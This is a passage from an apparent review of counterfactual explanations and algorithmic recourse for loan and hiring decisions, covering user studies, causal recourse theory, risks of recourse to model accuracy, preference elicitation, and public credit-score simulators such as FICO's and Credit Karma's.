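Experiment 2 replaced the counterfactual with feature attributions, which show each feature's weight as well as its rank. Participants saw a bar for each skill, with a length proportional to the skill's weight. This extra information did not raise the acceptance rate, and it made successful plans slightly slower when the timetable conflicted (p = 0.01).

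The long bar for the top skill seems to have led people to choose courses in that skill even when those courses came late. One participant took two astronomy courses because astronomy had "almost double the importance of the others". The slowdown was clear only among people who said they enjoy demanding thinking, perhaps because they paid more attention to the bar lengths.

In Experiment 3, participants received two counterfactuals. This raised the acceptance rate by almost 16 points compared with reason codes, and the advantage held for every kind of timetable. When one suggested route took two semesters and the other took three, most people picked the faster one, and their successful plans averaged 2.13 semesters, against 2.34 with reason codes.

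When both routes were slow, nearly everyone who succeeded took three semesters. Some wrote that they had no choice, although a two-semester plan existed. Participants apparently mistook the two examples for a complete list of the options.

Which format served these students better depends on the cost of delay. If the overall acceptance rates also held for the conflicting timetables, the outcomes were roughly these:

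| Format | Accepted in two semesters | Accepted in three | Rejected again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two counterfactuals | 4% | 84% | 12% |
| Reason codes | 46% | 26% | 28% |

On these figures, two counterfactuals are the better choice only if a late acceptance is worth at least about 73% as much as an early one. A late acceptance is probably worth less than that to a student facing eviction, but the counterfactuals are better for someone who can wait and cannot risk another rejection.

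### The format people preferred

In each experiment, about three-quarters of participants preferred the other format to reason codes, although successful plans took longer with it when the timetable conflicted. Those who preferred it liked having exact numbers and found the courses easier to choose. Participants who preferred reason codes valued the freedom, and one wrote that the list "reads like I have more of a choice".

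The gap between preference and outcome is real, but the way Upadhyay and colleagues asked the question may have widened it. They showed participants a résumé and both explanations without a timetable, which hid the counterfactual's main weakness. Participants also knew only their total number of successes, not their results with each format. Even so, a developer who chose a format by asking users would have picked the one that kept more students waiting. High ratings for ease and enjoyment, like those GAM Coach received, cannot rule out the same problem.

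### How far the result carries

Upadhyay and colleagues designed the timetable to include the conflict, so their experiments show that a counterfactual can lead people to worse plans, but not that it usually does. They argue that such conflicts are normal because no model has data on everything that matters to a person. That is plausible, but many of the missing facts would not change which plan is best. Budde and colleagues also make a qualified claim, that counterfactuals that do not match a user's needs may be worse than feature-based explanations.

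The task also suited reason codes unusually well. Every skill was measured in stars and each course added one star, so a course in the most important skill gained the most points. A lender might list "time since last missed payment, number of accounts, income", and an applicant could not tell from that ranking whether six more months without a missed payment would help more than a $5,000 raise.

Participants also lost nothing by doing too much. Without a target value they could not know when to stop, but they could use all four courses, so the missing value did little harm here. By contrast, an applicant who pays off more debt than necessary loses the use of that money.

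The participants also advised imaginary students, using a simple model and invented data. Upadhyay and colleagues expect more complicated situations to worsen the problem with counterfactuals, since more circumstances would be missing from the model. More complicated models would also make a short ranked list less informative, especially where the effect of one feature depends on another.

### Which interactive features would help?

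Editing the inputs would remove the guesswork. If a counsellor suspected that one course in A, two in B and one in C would be enough, they could enter the new star ratings and see the decision. Upadhyay and colleagues excluded this option because they assume that institutions will not let applicants test every possible plan. If an employer allowed edits, even a few attempts would let people check a faster plan before committing to it.

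The counsellor could use ranges to build the timetable's limits into the search. If A is limited to one extra star and B to two, the nearest remaining plan is the one that takes two semesters. Locking A would make the problem unsolvable, because four courses in B gain only 2.0 points. Rating A as "hard" would also be too imprecise, because it would penalize both the first and second courses in A, although only the second causes the delay.

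Some constraints cannot be expressed as a separate range for each feature. Suppose the spring courses in A and B meet at the same hour, so the student can take either but not both. The tool would need a rule covering both features, which GAM Coach's settings do not provide. Otherwise, it would have to ask by what date the student needs the job and have data on how long each change takes.

Showing more suggestions would help if one of them suited the student. Only one of the seven successful combinations was fast, so two chosen at random would include it 29% of the time and five would 71% of the time. But a tool that lists the nearest plans first would, in the example, show every successful three-course plan before the faster four-course one.

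These features help only if the user notices the conflict. Someone who accepts the first route because it is certain to succeed has no reason to set a range or request another plan. Most people in the GAM Coach study did change the settings, but the tutorial had taught them how, and they had no hidden deadline to remember. Upadhyay and colleagues call GAM Coach a promising candidate for testing on a task like theirs. Such a test should record how many people use the settings to deal with the timetable and how quickly the students get accepted.

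They also suggest making feature-based explanations interactive. For example, a tool could show a ranked list of features next to a counterfactual, so that anyone who could not make the changes in the counterfactual would know which other features to consider changing. Their experiments did not include that combination.

### A range instead of a single target

People who don't follow a counterfactual exactly need to know which other changes would still get them approved. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, tested a format that tells them some of this. A region counterfactual gives a range for each feature, such as an income of $412 to $1,013, instead of the single target that a point counterfactual gives, such as $854. The model approves every application whose features all fall within their ranges.

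The 252 participants each saw one type of counterfactual, presented as a table, a sentence or a set of number lines. They answered 12 questions about loan applications. Four were about which change to a rejected application would most likely lead to approval, four about whether a new application would succeed, and four about which feature of an approved application was closest to causing a rejection.

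| Measure (average) | Single targets | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 12 | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Self-reported understanding, out of 25 | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Confident predictions, out of 4 | 1.31 | 2.17 |

The participants' comments help to explain this large effect. With single targets, 45 of 125 people judged an application by whether it seemed close to the target. That can mislead, because an application near the target may fall just below the threshold while one further away gets approved. With ranges, 59 of 127 checked whether the values fell inside them, and 42 considered how much room each feature had left.

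Ranges contain more information than single targets, and the extra information helped in answering the questions. A single target cannot show which feature is closest to a boundary. The experiment also measured understanding rather than the quality of participants' plans.

Presenting the explanation as a table, sentences or number lines had no clear effect on understanding, but people took about six minutes with number lines and eight with sentences. A better chart may save effort, though changing the explanation's content affected understanding far more.

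Ranges would have helped the career counsellors only partly, because a range protects people against small deviations from a plan but does not reveal a different plan. In the example, any résumé with at least two extra stars in A and one in B gets accepted, and a region built around the counterfactual could show this. The faster plan adds only one star in A, so it lies outside that region.

In their comments, 69 of the 252 participants questioned why the explanations included particular changes. Some found certain changes illogical, such as requesting a larger loan. GAM Coach users had objected to the same kind of suggestion.

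### Do people want the nearest plan?

Tools that search for the smallest change assume that people will find it convincing and be willing to make it. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested both assumptions with 362 Japanese workers who were interested in a car loan. Participants submitted details of their own jobs, education and skills for an imaginary application. Two weeks later, all of them received a rejection with five plans, ranging from one change to a dozen.

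Participants used two seven-point scales to rate whether each plan was a reasonable explanation for the rejection (which Tominaga and colleagues call accepting the plan) and whether they would carry it out.

Distance had no detectable effect on acceptance. Some people found small changes unconvincing; one responded "That's it?" to a plan that only required a university degree instead of a junior-college one. Others found drastic plans persuasive because the plans made them feel inadequate. A participant whose plan included rising from ordinary employee to company president gave it the highest possible rating as an explanation.

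Willingness to act was highest for plans that required the smallest changes, fell as plans became more demanding, and then levelled off. The average rating was about 2.6, between "no" and "slightly no", so most people did not intend to follow most of the plans.

The participants who doubted the small changes had good reason to. Tominaga and colleagues rejected everyone under a hidden rule that compared the loan with the applicant's income, and they left income out of the plans. Each plan described a real person who earned enough to qualify, so copying that person's teleworking hours would not have secured the loan. The experiment shows how people react to plans that ask for smaller or larger changes, but not whether they would also doubt a small change that was enough.

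Ratings of other people's cases provide similar but weaker evidence. In *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations*, Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden (2022) asked 135 people to compare Wachter and colleagues' nearest-point search with CARE, a method that also tries to keep related features consistent and forbids impossible changes. Of the 135, 113 preferred CARE. However, participants always saw CARE first, and it offered five suggestions while the nearest-point search offered one, so order or variety could account for much of its lead.

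The results also depended on the data. With student records, where the nearest-point search sometimes made the student younger, people rated CARE as more realistic. With census records, the search often just made the person older, which is at least possible, and the two methods got similar ratings for realism.

### Measuring effort person by person

GAM Coach lets users rate how hard each change would be. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, estimated the difficulty from people's choices, using a weighted distance:

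d(x, x′) = Σ wᵢ · |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

Each change is divided by the range of its feature and then multiplied by wᵢ, a weight for how hard that feature is to change. If incomes among the lender's applicants span 10 units, debts span 5, and both weights are 1, the rejected applicant's $15,000 raise counts as 1.5 / 10 = 0.15 and the $10,000 debt cut as 1 / 5 = 0.20, so the raise comes first. If she finds raising her income twice as hard as reducing debt, the raise counts as 0.30 and the debt cut comes first.

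In a pilot with 20 people, Choudhury and colleagues chose the weights themselves and used the same ones for everyone. Participants chose between a plan that was closer by unweighted distance and one that was closer by weighted distance, and they picked the weighted one 36% of the time. One participant preferred moving to a government job over borrowing less, though the researchers had assumed the job change was harder. Weights based on a developer's idea of effort can therefore predict choices worse than no weights.

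In the main study, 41 people took part in two interviews of about an hour each. In the first, they chose between pairs of plans for 25 rejected loan applications, and Choudhury and colleagues used these choices to estimate each person's weights. In the second, participants chose between a plan that was closer by plain distance and one that was closer by their own weights. They picked the plan that matched their weights 80.2% of the time.

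In the interviews, participants also described limits they would not exceed. One refused any plan that required a credit score above 780, because it would take years of on-time payments. Another ruled out an income rise of more than 20%, because it would mean changing jobs. Whether a target was a round number made no difference.

From this, Choudhury and colleagues propose that people first discard plans that exceed one of their limits, then choose the one that takes the least personal effort. This rule predicted 27 of 32 choices, but those choices came from the interviews that inspired it, so it still needs to be tested on new people. The applications were also imaginary, and the study did not test whether people could have carried out the plans they chose.

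### What this means for ranking suggestions

The evidence supports keeping plans short, but not treating the nearest plan as the best one. A tool that ranks plans by plain distance should at least let users discard those that exceed their limits first. It should then rank the rest by how much effort users think each would take. GAM Coach's settings follow this pattern, though few applicants would spend an hour making comparisons to replace its preset multipliers with personal ones.

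Personal weights alone would not have solved the timetable problem. With a single weight for skill A, the first and second courses count as equally hard, and a career counsellor who had forgotten about the rent would not have given the delay any weight. The order of suggestions matters more when people tend to follow the first one they see. In the example, both the plain sum of the changes and the sum of their squares ranked the slower plan first.

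A tool could list each plan's changes alongside the time and money they require, and let the user sort by time or money. Lenders and colleges have some of this information, such as how long a missed payment counts against an applicant or when a course runs. Where it is missing, the tool could show several plans without ranking them and state that others exist, so a user whose options all look too slow has a reason to keep searching.

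## Theory: why a changed prediction is not yet advice

When a tool raises a loan applicant's income from $40,000 to $55,000, it changes one number in her file and leaves the rest alone. To raise her actual income that much, she has to find better-paid work, which will probably change other numbers in the file too. The counterfactual shows only that the file would get the loan if her income changed and everything else stayed the same.

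In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) describe what must be true before a counterfactual explanation can serve as advice. Each suggested change must correspond to a clear action. The distribution of the training data must show which changes are equally hard. It must be safe to ignore the rest of the person's life when suggesting a change. The model must also stay the same over time, have only two outcomes, and respond to increases in each feature in a consistent direction.

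Their main example is a lender whose model uses income and time in the current job. Someone who raises her income by changing jobs resets her time in the job to zero, so she may reach the suggested income and still not get the loan. Someone who waits for a raise also gains time in the job, so she may qualify with less than the suggested income. If the explanation mentions only income, the applicant may not know that changing jobs could count against her.

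Following a counterfactual can also backfire if the model's prediction reverses direction as a feature keeps changing. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so an applicant who overshoots the target loses the approval. In other cases, getting only part of the way can leave someone worse off than before, as a small capital gain did in the What-If Tool's census example. Lenders also set interest rates, so a plan that secures an expensive loan may be little use to someone who wants a cheap one. A lender that chooses the plan's target could choose the rate that earns it the most.

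### From edited inputs to actions

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, restate the search so that it looks for actions instead of inputs:

minimise over A:  cost(A), subject to f(x_A) giving the desired decision

Here A is an action, such as getting a raise, and x_A is the person's file after the action and all its consequences. Computing x_A requires structural equations that link the features.

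Suppose that in the loan example, better-paid work means commuting by car, and that each extra $10,000 of income brings $2,000 of debt. In units of $10,000, the structural equation is

debt = 0.2 × income + u

where u stands for everything else that affects the applicant's debt. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find u from her present file. With an income of 4 and a debt of 2, u is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2.
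2. Carry out the action by setting her income to 5.5.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on income. Her debt becomes 1.1 + 1.2 = 2.3, and her score becomes 11 − 6.9 = 4.1.

She has followed the tool's advice exactly and is still 0.9 points short. Each unit of income adds two points directly but costs 0.6 through the extra debt, a net gain of 1.4. The raise of 1.5 units therefore adds 2.1 points where she needed three, and the raise she actually needs is 3 / 1.4, or about 2.14 units. With other side effects, the same advice could be excessive or useless:

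| Effect of each extra $10,000 of income on debt | Score after a $15,000 raise | Raise she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by $2,000 | 5.9 | $11,500 |
| None | 5.0 | $15,000 |
| Rises by $2,000 | 4.1 | $21,400 |
| Rises by $7,000 | 1.85 | No raise is enough |

Side effects can also change which plan ranks first. In the previous section, each change was divided by its feature's range, so the $15,000 raise counted as 0.15 and the $10,000 debt cut as 0.20. A raise of $21,400 counts as 0.21, so cutting debt becomes the smaller change if it has no side effects.

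Karimi and colleagues give an example in which the standard advice overstates the change a person needs to make. A lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is $25,000 short, so a counterfactual would be to earn $25,000 more or save $5,000 more. But if people in her position save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to her balance, which together are enough to make up the $25,000.

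They also describe a farming team that wants a higher yield from a rice paddy. A counterfactual might suggest a site at a higher altitude, with all other inputs unchanged. But temperature falls by about a degree for every 100 metres climbed, so the predicted yield at the new site may not improve.

Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual generally produces exactly the predicted input if and only if the features the person acts on affect no other features. Ending up with a different input isn't always a failure, as the first row of the table shows, but success is no longer guaranteed. The applicant could restore the guarantee by keeping her debt fixed, for example by refusing to buy the car. That also takes effort, but a distance formula counts it as zero because her debt has not changed.

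In a demonstration on German credit records, a standard search produced a plan for a 32-year-old man to wait six years. The causal search produced a plan to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which took 42% less effort by the researchers' formula. Across 50 rejected applicants, the standard plans took on average 39% more effort than the causal ones with one type of model and 65% more with another. The researchers fitted the structural equations to the data and then treated them as true, so these figures estimate how much effort causal knowledge would save applicants if someone had it.

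### Two meanings of a locked feature

On this analysis, the lock button is ambiguous. Karimi and colleagues distinguish features that cannot change, such as race, from features that a person can change only indirectly, through other actions, such as a credit score. A user who locks her credit score probably means that she can't set it directly. The tools described so far hold the score constant, even though it would change if she paid off a loan.

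Budde and colleagues make the same distinction for savings. One person can raise them directly by selling possessions, while another's will grow only if she earns more. A tool could offer two settings, "I can't change this directly" and "this will stay the same", but it would need structural equations to use the first.

### When nobody knows the equations

Wachter and colleagues defend counterfactuals that need no causal knowledge. But they also suggest that a tool could calculate a change in income together with a change of career, so that the result describes a realistic case. For that, someone would have to know how a career change affects the other features.

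That knowledge is hard to get. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove that when an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee recourse without the true structural equations, whatever the amount or type of data. Their proof uses two sets of equations with a hidden factor that is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to K. In some circumstances, one set returns the factor and the other returns K minus the factor. Both produce the same distribution of results across a population, so nobody can tell them apart, even with a randomised experiment. But for a person whose file implies that her hidden factor is 0, one set predicts 0 after the action and the other predicts K.

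A simpler version of the difficulty arises in the loan example. Suppose half of all applicants take on $4,000 of debt with each extra $10,000 of income, and the other half take on none. The average is $2,000, as before, so a tool that relies on the average suggests a raise of $21,400. Applicants who take on no debt need only $15,000, while those who do take on debt need $37,500 and will be rejected again if they get only the suggested raise.

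The paper proposes two ways to work with incomplete knowledge. The first requires the expected score, taken over many equations that fit the data, to clear the threshold by a margin that grows with the uncertainty. The second estimates the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant. In tests on synthetic and partly synthetic loan data, both gave more reliable recommendations than a single best guess at the equations.

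A safety margin means the applicant needs a larger raise. Suppose the tool's estimate of 0.2 units of extra debt per unit of income has a standard deviation of 0.1. For a raise of r units, the expected gain is 1.4r points, with a standard deviation of 0.3r. For the gain to reach three points even at one standard deviation below expectation, 1.1r must equal 3, which is a raise of about $27,300. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, this raise succeeds 84% of the time, compared with half the time for the $21,400 raise. Both of the paper's methods also assume that the researcher knows which features affect which others, which data cannot establish without further assumptions.

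### Inputs unlike any real case

A search that changes features separately can produce combinations that never occur, such as a 19-year-old with a doctorate. The model still gives a score, but the training data has no such case to check it against. Developers judge a model by its average error on real cases, and two models that disagree only about 19-year-olds with doctorates have the same average error, so testing on real cases cannot show which of them is right.

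An applicant who reached the strange combination would still get the loan, even though her score meant little, as long as the lender kept using the model and nobody looked at her file. But she may be unable to reach it, and the approval would not be evidence that she can repay.

The usual remedy is to restrict the search to plausible inputs. Budde and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it is at least as likely as the person's current file under a statistical model of the data. This standard is easy to meet when the current file is already unusual. A plausible change may also be one the person cannot make. Karimi and colleagues point out that the data may contain someone just like the applicant but with a higher credit score, yet she still cannot raise her score directly.

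Plausibility becomes harder to achieve as people lock more features. Budde and colleagues measured this on partly synthetic loan data with four changeable features, randomly choosing which ones each simulated applicant could change. They used an exact solver, which had the true equations and searched only among plausible results, and a neural network, which was only penalized for implausible results during training.

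| Features the applicant can act on | Exact solver: has a working plan | Neural network: has a working plan | Neural network: result is plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 99.9% | 89% |
| 3 | 80% | 99.5% | 69% |
| 2 | 54% | 99% | 48% |
| 1 | 22% | 84% | 26% |

When an applicant can change only one feature, the exact solver usually finds no plan, while the network usually produces one that leads to an unlikely combination of features. The average cost of the plans hardly changed, so a developer who watched only the cost would miss both problems. The exact solver's failures are especially informative because they occurred even though it had the causal knowledge that real tools lack.

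### Models and lives that change before the next application

Lenders routinely retrain their models, so a model may change before a borrower finishes carrying out a plan. Barocas and colleagues mention that lenders may retrain because of recessions or changes in borrowers' behaviour, including changes caused by the lender's own explanations.

Counterfactuals are especially vulnerable to this. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) proves that if larger changes always take more effort, the easiest counterfactual lies exactly on the boundary between approval and rejection, with no margin. Suppose that while the applicant carries out her plan, the lender retrains its model and the weight on debt rises from 3 to 3.5. Ignoring side effects, the plan to earn $15,000 more now gives a score of 11 − 7 = 4, and the plan to owe $10,000 less gives 8 −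 3.5 = 4.5, so the lender rejects her again under either plan.

A raise of $20,000 would still have been enough after this change, so an extra $5,000 of income would have been a sufficient margin, but she could have known that only in hindsight. A tool can suggest a change that goes past the decision boundary, and past versions of the model can give some indication of how far the boundary tends to move, but they can't be used to predict a recession.

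The strongest reply is to make the lender honour the counterfactual even if the model changes, as Wachter and colleagues propose. An applicant could use GAM Coach's signed receipt to prove which counterfactual she was given. But this doesn't help if her own circumstances change, for example because she loses her job halfway through the plan.

A person may also come to qualify just by waiting. Barocas and colleagues describe someone who could qualify either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in his job for another six months. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, he would do better to wait. A tool that treats income and time in the job as numbers to edit cannot show that waiting is the better option.

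Beretta argues that causal recourse has the same gap, because its equations usually include an action's effects but not their timing. In the salary example, the extra $3,000 of savings would take about a year to build up. He adds delays to the links between features and counts waiting as part of a plan's burden. He also warns, based on partly synthetic data, that ignoring time can worsen inequality for disadvantaged groups.

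### A better score without a better borrower

The lender's model predicts who will repay. If a plan raises an applicant's score without making her more likely to repay, she gets a loan she may default on. Fokkema and colleagues ask what happens to the model's accuracy when many rejected people follow its counterfactuals, and they consider two extremes. In what they call the compliant case, people who reach the boundary become as likely to repay as others already there. In the defiant case, their features change but their chance of repaying does not, which can happen even when they follow the advice in good faith. Their example is someone who takes cough drops, which may change a symptom-based Covid prediction but not the infection.

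For the best possible model, people at the boundary have a 50% chance of repaying, because there the evidence for and against them balances. Let s be the share of all applicants whom the lender rejects and who then follow the advice, and let q be the share of this group who would have repaid anyway. Rejecting the whole group is wrong for a share q of them. After they reach the boundary, the lender approves them all, which is wrong for half of them in the compliant case and for 1 − q in the defiant case. The share of wrong decisions among all applicants therefore rises by

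s × (½ − q) in the compliant case, and s × (1 − 2q) in the defiant case

The best model rejects only people who are more likely to default than to repay, so q is below one half and both amounts are positive. This result, the paper's central theorem, holds for any cost formula that assigns higher values to larger changes, and for any pattern of who follows the advice, as long as some rejected people do.

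In the paper's worked example, half of all applicants would repay, and everyone the lender rejects follows the advice. The theorem then gives these outcomes:

| Share of all applicants | No recourse | Compliant | Defiant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and repay | 44% | 69% | 50% |
| Approved and default | 6% | 31% | 50% |
| Rejected but would have repaid | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Rejected and would have defaulted | 44% | 0% | 0% |
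| Wrong decisions | 12% | 31% | 50% |

Fokkema and colleagues call recourse harmful whenever the last row increases, which is too strong for the compliant case. For every 100 applicants, recourse adds 25 repaid loans and 25 defaults. Counting wrong decisions hides the benefit of the repaid loans, because it treats a correct rejection as just as good as a repaid loan. If a default costs the lender as much as a repaid loan earns, the lender breaks even, and 25 people repay loans they would not otherwise have received. The other 25 may be worse off than if the lender had rejected them again. Fokkema and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions might differ if the framework gave lenders and users separate losses.

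The defiant case is clearly bad for the lender because, apart from the 6% who would have repaid anyway, all the extra applicants approved in that column default.

Fokkema and colleagues also tested the compliant case with ten types of model. Wrong decisions increased for all ten on two of the three synthetic datasets, and in most tests on census and home-credit records. The exceptions mostly involved inaccurate models, as their theory predicts. On a dataset of nested circles, for example, a linear model's error rate fell from 52% to 36% after recourse. Nobody followed advice in these tests, and for the real datasets a second model estimated each person's outcome after the change.

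Lenders might respond by raising their threshold. Suppose that applicants can gain up to three points by following advice, and that the lender raises its threshold from 5 to 8. Everyone who used to qualify can still do so with some effort, but the applicant with a score of 2 can reach only 5, so the same people get loans as before. Fokkema and colleagues prove that in the defiant case, the lender's best error rate is then the same as it was without recourse, so the applicants' effort achieves nothing. In the compliant case, the error rate can fall because borrowers must reduce their risk of default before getting the loan.

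In *Consequences of Recourse In Binary Classification* (2023), a plain-language summary, Fokkema says that counterfactuals can still give insight into a model when nobody has to act on them.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) tries to repair the advice. It traces the problem to features that predict an outcome without causing it. For example, some keywords may be common in the CVs of qualified candidates, but adding them does not make anyone more qualified. The method recommends only actions expected to improve the real outcome, and adapts the model so that people who improve also get accepted. This addresses the defiant case. As *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) explains, one version of the method requires the full structural equations, while the other requires only knowledge of which variables cause which but relies on less accurate average effects.

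Applicants would also have to improve well past the decision boundary to keep accuracy from falling. If 10% of a rejected group would have repaid, rejecting the whole group is wrong for 10% of them. Approving them after recourse is at least as accurate only if at least 90% then repay. A lender that cared about profit would accept a much lower repayment rate.

### Teaching the tool what a person can do

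The applicant has some of the missing knowledge, and several recent methods try to collect it. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) introduced PEAR, an early method that asks people questions to learn how burdensome different actions are for them. *Personalized Causal Recourse* (Tampieri, De Toni and Giudici, 2026) applies the same kind of questioning to causal recourse.

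Kancheti, Vigneswaran and colleagues (2025), in *HARE*, ask people to compare whole plans instead of rating features. In their example, someone with an income of 100 and a credit score of 20 says she would rather change her income. Taken literally, her answer means she must raise her income to 150. If she had seen complete plans, she might have preferred an income of 110 and a credit score of 25. Comparing plans also lets people consider side effects that the program has no equations for, if they notice them.

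HARE starts with a plan from any existing method and generates varied alternatives around it. It moves each alternative as close to the boundary as possible, then asks the user to choose between pairs until one plan is left. It allows 30 questions in total, which it can spread over five rounds, each starting from the previous round's winner.

Kancheti and colleagues used a program to simulate users in their tests. For each case, they drew a hidden favourite plan at random from the boundary, and the program always chose whichever plan was closer to it. In one set of results on census data, the average distance from the final plan to the favourite fell from 0.93 without questions to 0.69 with one round and 0.58 with five. Choosing at random gave 1.01, so the answers guided the search. But a real person may have no fixed favourite, contradict herself, or give up long before the thirtieth question.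 The median participant in the GAM Coach study stopped after three rounds of plans. Moving every option to the boundary also leaves no margin for change if the model is retrained.

Budde and colleagues ask people, before the search begins, to sort features into those they can and cannot act on. People may also rank the features they can act on or rate how hard each would be to change. This keeps the tool from starting with plans they can't carry out. Here too, all the answers were simulated. When the neural network did not use the rankings, 85% of simulated applicants got a plan that included the change they liked least. Using the rankings cut this to 3% to 4%, but it also cut the share of plausible results from 89% to between 53% and 63%. When applicants also ruled out some features, about 44% still got their least preferred remaining change.

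Budde and colleagues also simulated a society in which each person could change only two features, and race influenced which two. Most white applicants could change their income or savings, while most others could change only the size or length of the loan. Race affected nothing else in the data, yet the groups' plans differed in how much effort they required and how plausible they were. An auditor who assumed that everyone could change every feature would have missed this difference. Because the profiles are invented, the simulation shows how such a gap could arise but not how large it is in practice.

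*Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2026) deals with a lender that has only part of an applicant's file. The paper's program decides what to ask for next by how much each item would add to the available explanations, relative to the cost of supplying it. Some items matter only in combination. For example, a past illness may do little to help predict whether an applicant will repay until the lender learns that she missed a payment, which the illness could explain. In that case, the program would ask about the missed payment first.

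The researchers tested the method on seven public datasets. It needed substantially fewer items than existing methods, with similar accuracy, and its recourse was more actionable by their measures. An applicant may find it much easier to supply a document than to change her circumstances. But the program can only request features that the model uses, so it would never record that she faces eviction next month.

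None of these three tests involved people using the tool. Studies such as GAM Coach's are still the best evidence that people's stated or revealed preferences differ enough to matter.

Personal questions also intrude on users' privacy. Barocas and colleagues describe the paradox that a lender would have to intrude on someone's life, by learning about her health, family and plans, in order to respect her choices. A tool can partly address this by running in the user's browser, as GAM Coach's demonstration does. It then need not send her constraints to the lender, but it has to give her browser a copy of the model.

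### What an interface can fix

An interface can close some of the gap between edits and actions with simple bookkeeping. It could ask how the applicant plans to raise her income, and if she chooses a new job, reset her time in the job to zero. It could count a mortgage as one of her accounts, recalculate monthly payments when the loan period changes, and add a year to her age if the plan takes a year. These consequences follow from what the features mean, so working them out requires no causal research. The interface could also let her set ranges, choose an interest rate and ask for a margin beyond the threshold.

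Describing the other problems in the interface doesn't solve them, but a warning helps. A tool can list the features it assumes will stay the same, including ones the plan doesn't mention. It can show how many real applicants resemble the suggested input, give the date of the model, and state whether the lender will honour the plan after retraining. If the features an applicant has locked leave no plausible plan, the tool should report that instead of offering an implausible one. An applicant who knows that the $15,000 figure assumes unchanged debt can at least consider whether a new job would mean buying a car.

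That leaves questions that the applicant, the lender and the developer cannot answer when she applies. She does not know exactly how her spending will respond to a higher income. The lender does not know whether she will repay after following the plan, or what its model will look like in two years. Barocas and colleagues recommend collecting long-term records of how earlier applicants went from rejection to approval. Such records would replace guesses with averages for people in similar positions and show how often plans fail, but they could not guarantee the result for any one applicant.

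## Systems in public use: credit simulators, legal duties and limits on access

The main what-if tools open to the public are credit-score simulators. A credit score is a number that lenders use to judge risk, based on a credit bureau's records of a person's loans, cards and missed payments. In a simulator, the user picks an action, such as paying off a card, and sees an estimate of the resulting score. Credit Karma, an American personal-finance website, launched its simulator in 2008 (Lingen, *A new, improved Credit Score Simulator*), a decade before the What-If Tool.

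### What users can change

Experian's *How Does a Credit Score Simulator Work?* explains that some simulators test one action at a time and others test combinations. FICO added combinations to its own simulator in 2016, and FICO (2026) introduced another for people preparing to apply for a mortgage. Capital One offers a free one in its CreditWise app. The tools simulate different scores:

| Simulator | Score it simulates | Actions the provider mentions |
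|---|---|---|
| Experian | FICO Score 8 | Missing a payment, paying down a card, getting a higher credit limit |
| Credit Karma | VantageScore 3.0, a rival to the FICO score | Closing the oldest card, taking out a loan, transferring a balance |
| CreditWise | FICO Score 8 | Opening a card |
| FICO's mortgage simulator | Several FICO versions common in mortgage lending | Paying all bills on time, paying down cards, applying for credit |

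Credit simulators let users ask what-if questions. Their providers do not describe a search for the smallest change that would reach a given score, so a user with a target score has to guess which actions to try.

The simulators have one advantage over the research tools: they start from actions instead of features. Suppose a user has three accounts, aged ten, eight and six years, and owes $3,000 on cards with a combined limit of $10,000. She asks the simulator about opening a card with a $5,000 limit. The average age of her accounts would fall from eight years to six, and the application would add a credit inquiry, both of which tend to lower a score. She would also be using 20% of her combined limit instead of 30%, which tends to raise it. In ViCE she would have to work out these side effects herself.

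The simulator still relies on guesses for some of them, such as the card's credit limit, which nobody knows before she applies. If the issuer granted a limit of only $1,000, she would be using 27% of her credit. Credit Karma sends each simulation to the credit bureau TransUnion, which scores it with the actual formula. The score can therefore be wrong for the file she ends up with, even if it is exactly right for the simulated one.

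### Deleting a debt is not paying it

FICO also supplies a simulator to mortgage professionals, who use it on an applicant's behalf and can print a plan for her. In *FICO Score Mortgage Simulator User Guide*, Hirekatur and Quinn (2025) explain that the professional can change account balances, the status of overdue accounts, and entries for debts sent to a collector. The tool makes some related changes automatically. For example, lowering the balance of an overdue account also lowers the amount past due. But if the professional marks an account as no longer overdue, Hirekatur and Quinn recommend entering the payment as a separate change.

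The option for debts in collection simulates deleting the entry from the credit report, which is easy to confuse with paying the debt. The versions of the FICO score in this tool still count a paid-off collection against the applicant, so she could pay the whole debt and get none of the simulated gain. She needs to know whether the professional tested deletion or payment.

Mortgage applicants also have three scores, one from each national bureau, and the simulator marks either the middle or the lowest as representative. Suppose an applicant's scores are 640, 660 and 680, and the lender uses the middle one. If deleting an entry that only the third bureau holds raises her 680 to 700, as the simulator predicted, her middle score is still 660 and her application is no stronger.

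### Why a simulated score is not a lender's decision

Lenders may not use the score that the tool simulates. Best Egg, an American lender, says in *What scoring model is the Credit Score Simulator based on* that its simulator uses VantageScore 3.0, while lenders tend to base decisions on FICO scores. Capital One warns that a user's lender may not use FICO Score 8. Its CreditWise tool used to simulate VantageScore 3.0, according to the company's *How to use a credit score simulator*.

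Even an accurate simulated score is only part of a lending decision. Experian says that simulators cannot determine whether a lender will approve someone, or account for how income, employment and assets affect that person's chances. The rejected applicant in the loan example could use a simulator to test the effect of repaying debt, but not of a $15,000 raise. The simulator also would not show her the lender's threshold.

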